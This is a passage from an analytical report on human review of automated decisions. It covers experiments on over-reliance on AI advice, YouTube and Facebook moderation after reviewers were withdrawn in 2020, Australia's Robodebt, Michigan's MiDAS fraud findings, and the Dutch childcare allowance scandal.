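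The form of the advice may matter too. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. One group had an AI assistant that suggested a single provision and gave a reason. A second group had an assistant that set out arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Everyone with an assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

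When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The difference was clearest when the wrong provision was plausible or too broad. A single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than they were with no help. The participants were ordinary users, and a paid moderator would know the rules better. But a platform that measures its moderators by speed has a reason to prefer the single suggestion.

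### Why some reviewers resisted bad advice

The hotline staff had information besides the score, because they heard the call and could search the county's records themselves. Part of the fault was that the software counted some past events as zero, but staff could still find those events in the records. Green and Chen's participants had no comparable source. Independent information is not enough by itself, though. Skitka's students had gauges they knew to be perfect and still missed errors, although they were also busy with the joystick and a gauge stayed in its danger zone for only ten seconds.

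The hotline staff also had time to search, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped. They ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well, the same worry Bainbridge had about the second generation of control-room workers. They also cite earlier research linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on software. But more time does not always help. In the advert study, reviewers without AI findings marked far fewer scenes than those with findings, even when they took at least as long.

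Hotline staff were also allowed to reject the score, although the most serious cases required a supervisor's approval. The EDPS warns that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of what will happen to them if it turns out to be right. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

They also wanted feedback, because they could not judge the AI system or themselves without knowing how their decisions turned out. Moderators have the same difficulty if nobody tells them which of their decisions were reversed on appeal. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a working system that collects some of this information. The system's labels don't directly remove any videos. It sends only uncertain cases to people, but staff also check samples of the automatic labels at the same rate as human ones,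 and labels corrected on appeal are used to retrain the software. The human reviewers learn from these corrections only if someone shows them.

These conditions were all present at the hotline, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues identified them partly by talking to county staff, and recommend testing them one at a time in controlled experiments.

### How close do these settings come to work under a quota?

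None of these studies compared reviewers with and without a quota. The flight simulator matched the pace of quota work, but the task was very different. Green and Chen's workers and the bankers and recruiters judged short profiles, which resembles working through a moderation queue, but they had no daily target and no manager watching their speed. The advert reviewers did a job much like moderation under far better conditions. A typical review with AI findings took 4.1 minutes and cost about $1.40, and reviewers could not submit it until they had played nearly the whole advert and answered every finding. The border guards in Wagner's example had 12 seconds per case, which is too short to watch a 15-second advert.

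The hotline was a real workplace with limited resources, but its staff could look into a case before deciding. Their results are a poor guide to whether a doctor who signs insurance denials in batches, without opening the files, would catch errors. That doctor may have more training than the hotline staff and full authority to refuse to sign, but sees none of the independent information that would reveal an error.

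Another difference is how often the software fails. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, and Sekwenz and her colleagues planted an error in half of the advice on illegal posts. Reviewers of a more accurate system see fewer errors and may become less alert to them. But people in a laboratory have little at stake, and some would probably take more care if a mistake could make a stranger lose a job or an account.

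For these reasons, an operator can't assume that its staff will match the catch rate in a published experiment. It can measure their rate by planting known errors in the normal queue, as the experimenters did, and then repeat the test with more time per case. The difference would show how many errors its staff miss because of the quota.

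## The withdrawal of human moderators in the 2020 pandemic

Companies usually choose when to cut human review, which makes the effects of doing so hard to isolate. In March 2020, the coronavirus pandemic largely forced them to cut it. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter emptied their offices and relied more on software to remove posts and videos. Dave (2020) reported that all three warned of more mistaken removals.

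The withdrawal of moderators in 2020 was a natural experiment, in which an outside event does roughly what a researcher might have done on purpose. The companies sent moderators home because of the pandemic, not because the software had become good enough or to save money. Google admitted in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that YouTube's automated systems were not always as accurate as its reviewers. It also promised to pay contract staff for the hours they lost, and Facebook (2020) promised to keep paying its contract reviewers. According to the New Zealand Herald, Facebook considered the work too sensitive for contractors to do at home, partly because it involves looking at people's private accounts.

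The withdrawal was still a messy experiment, because the companies kept some reviewers and changed their software and rules while the pandemic was changing what people posted. The first quarter of 2020, usually treated as the "before" period, includes the last two weeks of March, when reviewers were already leaving. The software was also older than the language-model systems that platforms have since adopted, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs.

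### YouTube's choice between two kinds of error

YouTube's software normally flags a suspicious video, and a reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. With far fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only videos they had time to check, which would leave some harmful videos up, or let the software remove videos without review, which would take down some that broke no rules.

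Suppose the software flags 100 videos, 60 of which break the rules, and reviewers have time for only 20. If YouTube removes only the violations they confirm, it takes down about 12 and leaves about 48 up. If it removes all 100 videos, it takes down all 60 violations but also 40 videos that break no rules. The second policy does less harm if leaving up a violation is more than five-sixths as harmful as a wrongful removal.

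YouTube chose over-enforcement, accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, though it knew this would also remove innocent videos of dares and challenges. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second.

The company also tried to limit the damage to people who posted videos. If no person had reviewed a video, it issued a strike (a penalty that counts towards closing a channel) only when it was very confident of a violation. It expected more appeals and put extra resources into handling them. These presumably included staff, because each appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

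### What the doubled overturn rate means

Tubefilter (2020) took the totals in the first three rows of this table from YouTube's quarterly report. The other rows follow from them.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
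| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

As with the two invented marketplaces, the overturn rate doesn't measure the error rate, because people appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals. Someone whose video broke no rules may not have bothered to appeal its removal if they received no strike.

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, so at least that share of removals was wrong if the appeal reviewers judged correctly. The share was about 14% if only one in ten people with a wrongly removed video appealed and all of them won, or 28% if only one in twenty appealed. The reinstatement and removal figures also cover slightly different sets of videos, because people have 30 days to appeal and some of the second quarter's appeals were about removals in the first.

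The error rate very probably rose, though its size is unknown. People appealed about as often per removal as before, but they won twice as often. For many videos, the appeal was now the first human review. Previously, a reviewer would have caught many of the software's mistakes before YouTube removed the videos.

Changed user behaviour is a weaker explanation for this. YouTube also attributed the rise in removals to people making more videos while at home, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. More uploads would mean more removals and appeals, but would not by themselves make an appeal more likely to succeed.

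YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but its own totals give an increase of 87%. Comparing with the first quarter can also exaggerate the rise, because that quarter's total was unusually low, by about two million videos according to WARC. The increase was only 27% from the second quarter of 2019, when there were 8,988,500 removals according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*.

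YouTube's policy mattered as much as its shortage of reviewers. Removing a flagged video without review has the same effect as lowering the confidence threshold for automatic removal. With the same shortage, YouTube could have chosen to under-enforce, which would have led to fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. The 2020 figures therefore can't show how many errors software must make when it works alone. They do show that reviewers had allowed YouTube to flag videos widely without removing everything it flagged.

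In September 2020 YouTube began bringing back more reviewers. *YouTube reverts to human moderators in fight against misinformation* (Barker and Murphy, 2020) reported that the software had proved overzealous. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said the company had decided to err on the side of caution while relying on machines that were less precise than people (Tubefilter, 2020). The return suggests YouTube thought its reviewers were worth paying for. But YouTube had called the change temporary from the start, so bringing reviewers back did not reverse a plan to do without them.

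### Facebook and Instagram without appeals

When Facebook (now Meta) cut back its reviewers, it also cut back appeals. On 16 March it told users that it didn't expect them to notice much difference. Three days later it said that it expected to make more mistakes, would never get to some user reports, and probably wouldn't review removed posts a second time, though people could still record that they disagreed. It also warned advertisers that it would wrongly reject more adverts and that appeals would be slower or fewer.

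Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter in any of the ten categories in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). On Facebook, appeals about adult nudity fell from 2.3 million to 12,600. *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020) gives these two numbers as totals for successful appeals of all kinds, apparently by mistake. Without appeals, Instagram had no overturn rate, the figure that had revealed a problem at YouTube.

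Staff looked at users' disagreements in bulk and restored posts when they found a problem, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). The results were very uneven. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that Instagram restored 16,200 posts in the first quarter after appeals against removals for child nudity or sexual exploitation, but restored ten posts in that category in the second quarter. At the same rate as before, it would have restored nearly 8,000.

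Facebook itself restored 533,000 posts that it had removed as terrorist content, compared with 199,200 in the first quarter. The EFF contrasts this with Instagram's few restorations to show the value of appeals, but by its own account none of the 533,000 followed an appeal. Restoring posts in bulk can correct a mistake that software has repeated thousands of times, once someone notices it, but it helps much less when the software has misclassified one person's post.

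Scott and Kayali report that platforms closed scores of Syrian activists' accounts overnight, often with no right to appeal. Campaigners and journalists in Syria rely on social media to document possible war crimes, so wrongful removals can hide evidence as well as silence the people who posted it.

### Self-harm and child exploitation

Some kinds of enforcement fell sharply without reviewers. The table shows how many posts and other items the company acted against. The figures come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020), except the first-quarter figures for self-harm and child exploitation, which come from the company's data sheet.

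| Items acted against in 2020 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

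Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president of integrity, gave two reasons for the falls. People could not easily review such graphic material at home with their families around them. Reviewers' decisions also train the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. If one decision let the software remove 50 copies, for example, losing 1,000 decisions would also mean 50,000 fewer automatic removals. According to Silicon Republic, Facebook said that this loss compounds over time.

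It's unlikely that users posted less of this material. Silicon Republic also reports that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 106% more reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in March 2020 than a year earlier. That figure covers much more than Instagram, but it makes it hard to believe that the amount of this material on Instagram halved.

The recovery in the third quarter is better evidence that the missing reviewers mattered, because the numbers changed when the reviewers left and changed back when they returned. By August most of Facebook's reviewers were back online, and a few had returned to offices, where they could handle graphic material. Instagram's numbers for self-harm and child exploitation then returned to about their earlier levels. Facebook had also improved its software by then, so the reviewers' return may not explain the whole recovery.

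Other figures fit this pattern less well. On Facebook itself, action against child exploitation rose while the reviewers were away. Action against self-harm content fell from 1.7 million items to 911,000, but Gizmodo notes that it had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the drop from 5 million happened by the end of March, so the pandemic can explain only part of it.

Counts of removals also don't measure how much harm got through. Facebook prioritized the most dangerous material, such as live videos, and assigned some full-time employees to child safety and suicide cases. If the remaining reviewers handled the worst cases, the harm may have grown by less than it appears from these counts. The usual way to check is to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. But Facebook prioritized removing content over measuring it, and could not calculate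 prevalence for violent content or adult nudity that quarter. For self-harm content, it estimated only that prevalence was below 0.05%.

### More action against hate speech

Facebook's best evidence for automation comes from hate speech. It acted against more than twice as many hate speech posts in the second quarter as in the first, and found 95% of them before a user reported them, up from 89%. Rosen credited new automation in several languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. When a French journalist asked whether people stuck at home had posted more hate, Rosen attributed the increase to automation.

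Figures for the third quarter partly support Rosen's account. The number of posts acted on stayed at about 22 million after most reviewers had returned, whereas a jump caused only by their absence would probably have shrunk. This shows that the software acted more often, but not that its decisions were correct. Few users could appeal decisions about their posts during the second quarter, and Facebook did not publish the prevalence of hate speech until November, when it reported 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, with no earlier figure for comparison.

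The moderators had a much lower opinion of the software. That month more than 200 of them signed an open letter, which Foxglove published as *Open letter from content moderators re* (2020). In the passage Engadget quotes, they wrote that the AI "wasn't up to the job" and removed important speech while self-harm content stayed up. They were protesting against having to return to the office during the pandemic, so they had reason to stress how much Facebook needed them. Their claim about self-harm fits the figures for the second quarter but not Instagram's recovery in the third.

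### Temporary rules that stayed

Facebook had promised that a reviewer would consider appeals over nudity, but in early 2021 it still made an exception for cases where the pandemic limited its capacity. Some of its emergency rules lasted much longer. These rules automatically closed certain reports and appeals before a reviewer saw them, but kept open those that looked most dangerous.

In May 2023 a user reported an Instagram post that denied the Holocaust, then appealed when Meta left it up. According to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, the pandemic rules were still in force and closed the appeal automatically. The user then took the case to the Board, which found that the post broke Meta's rules. A human reviewer might not have removed the post either, since reviewers assessed two of the six reports about it and found no violation. The Board asked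 Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all its pandemic automation policies, and in its *Holocaust Denial Post* Meta agreed to do so.

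## Inquiries into automated benefit decisions in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan planned to do without most of their human reviewers, whereas YouTube and Facebook lost theirs because of the pandemic and planned to bring them back. Public inquiries into the benefit systems could demand internal documents and testimony, so they reveal far more about who knew what than a platform's quarterly figures do. Dutch officials kept people in the process throughout, yet tens of thousands of parents still suffered, so the Dutch case helps test whether removing people caused the harm elsewhere.

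### What Australian officers did before Robodebt

Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare programme, pays benefits each fortnight, in amounts that depend on what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2004 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the earnings people had declared with the annual totals their employers gave the tax office. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most suspicious.

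Officers treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a debt. They asked the person for payslips. If those didn't settle the matter, they used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then worked out the benefit due for each fortnight. They could also clear up trivial mismatches, such as when a person had declared wages from "Maccas" and the tax record named McDonald's. They could spread an annual income figure evenly over the year only after trying every other way to find out what the person had actually earned each fortnight. The department warned in its own guidance that this averaging gave wrong results for people who had worked only part of the year.

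The department dropped these checks in two steps.

| Period | Who calculated the debt | What they used if the person sent no details | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | An officer | The employer's payroll records, with averaging as a last resort | About 20,000 a year |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | An officer | Averaged tax data | 100,000 selected |
| From September 2016 | Software | Averaged tax data | About 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |

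In the first step, officers stopped contacting employers but still did the calculations by hand. In the second, software took over the letters, the calculation and the debt notice. An officer became involved only if the software could not accept what someone had entered, or if the person managed to reach one. The online system of 2016 sent many notices that no member of staff had seen, so the EDPS's description of staff who passed on debt notices without proper review doesn't fit it.

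*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the royal commission's report, lists the shift in the burden of proof among the scheme's main departures from earlier practice. Recipients now had to show that they didn't owe money, sometimes for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed, and others wouldn't help. The department had stopped using its powers to demand payroll records, and recipients had no such powers.

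The department also made it hard to reach a person by deliberately leaving its compliance team's phone number off the letters, to push people into responding online. In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of recipients had got in touch after the first letter, so the department had good reason to expect that most people would not reply. Some recipients had moved house since they last claimed. If someone didn't reply, the software averaged their income and issued a debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

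Replying to the letter didn't always help. It asked people to "confirm" their income, and many confirmed a correct annual total. Nobody had warned them that the software would divide it evenly across the year.

### How averaging creates a false debt

A simplified, hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn up to $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, which then falls by 50 cents for each further dollar earned.

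A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she earns nothing, declares no income and receives the full benefit, $6,500 in all. The tax office records $26,000 of income for that year and Centrelink records none, so comparing the two produces a $26,000 discrepancy, although she has reported her income correctly.

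If her employer recorded the whole year as her period of employment and she never sees the letter, the software divides $26,000 by 26 fortnights.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

The apparent overpayment comes to $5,850 over 13 fortnights. The scheme automatically added a 10% "recovery fee" if a person didn't respond, which brings her debt to $6,435, although she owes nothing. An officer with the payroll records would have seen that her wages stopped mid-year. The software would also have detected this if the employer had given the right end date, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

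Glenn investigated a very similar complaint. Ms H had stopped working for a business in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit, telling Centrelink at the time that the job had ended. Tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the system gave her a debt of $5,874.53. She asked for a reassessment and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed the decision but repeated the software's mistake, finding that she had worked there all year. Nine days later a debt collector demanded immediate payment. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

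Averaging can also make a debt too small. Suppose someone on the same invented benefit earns $800 every second fortnight and declares none of it. The real overpayment over four weeks is $350. Averaging turns the earnings into $400 a fortnight and finds an overpayment of only $300, because it applies the $100 allowance twice instead of once. The averaged debt is usually too high when averaging moves wages from a time without benefit to a time with it, and too low when it moves them into fortnights with unused allowance. Glenn asked the department how often each happened, but the department had never modelled it.

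Critics of the scheme often quoted a 20% error rate, which was the share of people who received a letter about a discrepancy and, after explaining it, turned out to have no debt. Glenn objected that asking for an explanation is not an error, and that the share had been between 17% and 26% under the manual process. He was right that the figure isn't an error rate, but it doesn't show that the debts were accurate either. It leaves out everyone who was given a debt because they didn't reply. Officers under the manual process had also taken the most suspicious files first, so the share of harmless discrepancies should have risen as the department worked through the rest. It stayed at about 20%, which may mean that some harmless discrepancies were now being recorded as debts.

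The size of Australia's Robodebt scheme is clearer than its accuracy. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for those whose debts, once recalculated on proper evidence, were at least as large as the amount they had repaid. The totals therefore cover all debts that lacked a legal basis, and the number of people who owed nothing must be smaller.

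Under-enforcement was also a real problem before the scheme. Officers left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined because checking them cost too much. But the royal commission thought the 20,000 files they opened each year probably already accounted for most of the money owed. A discrepancy does not necessarily mean that someone owes a debt, and the department's own risk ratings had ranked the unopened files lowest.

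### Nearly five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 two ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Within about three weeks the Department of Human Services had a draft Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required and that the way of calculating payments would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the submission.

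The online system began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by Christmas the news was full of reports of people with plainly wrong debts. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in February 2017 a staff member named Taylor, worried that the department's head was being misled, emailed her about a "very dramatic change" in how compliance staff assessed income. Staff therefore had a way to escalate concerns, but the scheme continued even after this warning reached the head of the department.

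The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was probably the best chance to stop the scheme. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The opinion cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and said the plan had since changed to let people correct their income data. This was untrue, because the plan had included that opportunity from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

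Glenn's report in April 2017 criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help, but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited it against anyone who questioned the scheme's legality. This is close to what Green feared from oversight policies, since a check that missed the fault made the scheme harder to challenge. The report also led the department to add the phone number, send letters by registered post, accept bank statements and refer more complicated cases to officers, but the department kept averaging, which was the fault the report had missed. In July 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) acknowledged that although the calculation had not changed, the information going into it had.

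Meanwhile, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, set aside some recipients' debts because an average alone could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those debts as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal but chose not to. First-level rulings were unpublished, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily learn of them. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues' framework, the tribunal corrected individual decisions, but nobody used its rulings for systemic oversight.

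In one of these rulings, in 2018, a tribunal member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The ruling and the article together prompted Social Services to consult a law firm. In August 2018 the firm sent draft advice that averaging tax data in this way was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or asked the firm to finish it.

The practice ended only after two lawsuits in the Federal Court. During the first, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that the debt had no legal basis. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that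 it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

Some recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these failures directly. The commission recommended that agencies finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on social security, and that the agencies bring important ones to senior officials' attention. It asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Under the three-month rule, officials would have had to finish the 2018 draft or explain in writing why they hadn't by that November, a year before the scheme stopped, though they could still have given a bad reason. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, expects the reforms to protect individuals better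 but to do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

The cost model explains some of the department's persistence. A false debt was a loss to the recipient but counted towards the department's savings, at least until a court ordered the money back, so the operator's share of the harm was negative. Better checking would have reduced the savings the department had promised. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. It never achieved those savings in full, partly because the website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

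### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan also had good reason to want a better system. Unemployment there peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024). A state audit found that the overwhelmed agency had failed to catch an estimated $260 million in overpayments and fraud (Michigan Public, 2011). In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud.

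Around the same time, the agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, according to press accounts. Unemployment had fallen well below its peak by then, so the agency might have cut some of those jobs even without MiDAS. But the layoffs left fewer people to look at the new system's output.

Former claimants described the procedure in a lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, and a federal appeals court took their account as true for the purposes of a 2019 ruling. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what claimants had reported and what employers or other records showed. It then sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, or gave certain answers, the software could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the facts. The claimant could then owe the overpayment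 plus a penalty of four times that amount.

The claimants also described a calculation much like Robodebt's. MiDAS spread a person's earnings over a quarter, so someone who worked in January, lost the job and truthfully reported no income in March could appear to have lied. Michigan's version was harsher in that it accused people of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and neither averaged earnings nor an unanswered questionnaire is evidence of intent.

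### What Michigan's reviews found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In August 2017 the agency reported on a larger set. It found errors in 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

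"Wrong" here means that the finding of fraud did not stand. Some of these people may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. The agency also didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the whole gap between 85% and 44% can't be credited to staff involvement. Staff may have received cases with stronger evidence or of a different kind.

If staff had worked on the 40,195 software-only cases with the same 44% error rate as in the cases they did work on, there would have been roughly 17,700 false findings instead of 34,200, and about 16,500 fewer people would have been wrongly accused of fraud. But no agency should accept a 44% error rate for an accusation that can cost someone several times their benefits. "Some part" could also mean very little, since we can't tell from the figure whether staff had the time or authority to reject what the software proposed.

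Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found a 92% error rate, because only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed. This figure is the overturn rate among appealed cases rather than the error rate among all fraud findings. It is close to the 85% from the agency's own review, probably because false findings were so common that almost anyone who appealed had a good case. Many people couldn't appeal in time because the agency had not properly notified them of the accusation, as the auditor found in April 2016.

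In autumn 2015, before these reviews were complete, the agency said that employees would start to double-check the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The pandemic then put human checking under heavy strain. According to a later audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals from 2020 to 2022 and closed 99.9% of them after a manual review. It also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed about 73% of them, partly through automatic rules. About 800,000 investigations remained open, and the agency had made no payments connected with nearly 80% of them.

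These figures count completed work and don't show whether the reviewers' decisions were correct. They do suggest that checking claims before payment can delay benefits. An honest claimant may wait months for money meant to replace lost wages, although the agency also avoids paying criminals while it investigates. This delay doesn't justify the earlier system, which avoided it by immediately accusing many honest claimants, but an agency that restores human review without enough staff can still do serious harm.

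### Was the fault in the rule or in the missing review?

Both systems used a bad rule and lacked people to check the results. These faults have different remedies, so it matters which did more harm. One way to find out is to imagine correcting only one of them.

Between July 2015 and June 2016, Australian officers worked through the selected cases by hand and averaged the tax data of anyone who didn't reply. Under this process, an officer would have calculated the same false debt of $5,850 for the warehouse worker. People who did reply had a better experience than they would later have online, because each spoke to an officer who could explain what was needed and enter the right figures. Officers could do little for the majority who didn't reply, since the department no longer let them contact employers.

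If Australia had kept the software but given it a lawful rule, under which it could not issue a debt without real fortnightly earnings, the false debts caused by averaging would have disappeared even with no officer present. Glenn was satisfied that the system calculated debts correctly if someone entered the right income for each fortnight. The software would still have made some mistakes that an officer would have noticed, such as counting wages twice because an employer appeared under two names.

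This suggests that the unlawful rule caused most of the harm, and that the lack of review spread it to far more people and added other errors. But the two causes can't be fully separated. Officers had been able to avoid averaging because they collected payroll records, which was the expensive part of their job. When the department stopped collecting them, it needed a substitute and chose an average, which was unlawful but made it possible to do without the officers.

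IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summed up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is right only if the human had enough power to intervene. An officer who could demand payroll records, or stop the scheme after the first tribunal rulings, would have prevented most of the false debts. Officers who averaged income by hand were also in the loop, but they made no difference to someone who had never seen the letter.

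Michigan's bad rule treated a discrepancy, and then a failure to respond, as proof of dishonesty. By the rough calculation above, which draws on the findings that staff helped make, staff review might have prevented about half of the false findings that the software made alone. Preventing the rest would have required a different rule, or staff with much more freedom to reject the existing one.

### The Dutch system kept its reviewers

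Dutch parents who work or study can receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later, when it may ask for proof of what the parents spent. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score new applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model learned from earlier applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect.

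One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so the model made officials more likely to investigate some foreign parents than Dutch parents in otherwise similar circumstances. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority did not need nationality for that purpose.

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed these files did not know why the model had selected them. Suppose one parent has a high score because she claimed more hours of childcare than her working hours could explain, and another has a high score partly because she is Moroccan. The reviewer sees only that both applications are high-risk. She can check the hours if she thinks to, but she cannot tell that nationality raised the second score, so she has no reason to discount it or to warn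 anyone about the model. The officials had some of the same means as the Allegheny County hotline staff, including the power to ask for more information, but they started with a suspicion and no explanation for it.

The worst of the harm came from what officials did after they found a problem, although the weakness in the review was real. For years the authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance if parents could not prove that they had paid all of their own share of the costs. Suppose childcare costs €12,000, with €10,000 covered by the allowance and €2,000 by the parents, but their records prove only €11,500 of spending. A proportionate correction would reduce the allowance to about €9,583, and the parents would repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach, they owed the full €10,000. Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually ruled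 out a normal repayment plan.

A careful reviewer with every document would have reached the same €10,000. Dutch parents could go to officials, file an objection and appeal to judges, but the same rule applied at every stage. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this strict reading of the law for years, so parents who appealed all the way also lost. The rule was therefore not unlawful in the way averaging was in Australia, where the tribunal had rejected it.

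In one of the best-known groups of cases, officials also selected the families, so the risk model can't explain why they were targeted. In 2014 a team looking for organised fraud suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and treated all its customers as suspects. The team stopped parents' allowances without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017, found it disproportionately harsh and called for compensation.

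Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority's benefits office, had reached a similar conclusion some months earlier, writing in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Like the lawyers who warned about averaging in Australia, she reported the fault to people with the power to correct it, which she didn't have herself. Managers didn't follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

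In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Most of these failures did not result from removing human oversight. The reviewers lacked information about the risk scores, which made one part of their review close to nominal, and better explanations might have exposed the use of nationality sooner. Adding reviewers would mostly have subjected more parents to the all-or-nothing rule. The courts did not require officials to consider whether demanding the full amount was proportionate until October 2019, when the Council of State abandoned its strict reading of the law.

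## Court records on insurance denials and dismissals by algorithm

Lawsuits, like public inquiries, can force an organisation to hand over internal documents, but many end before a judge decides what happened. Patients have sued the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth over denials made with the help of software, and drivers have sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Cigna, UnitedHealth and Uber all replied that people had made the disputed decisions, so the courts have had to consider how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

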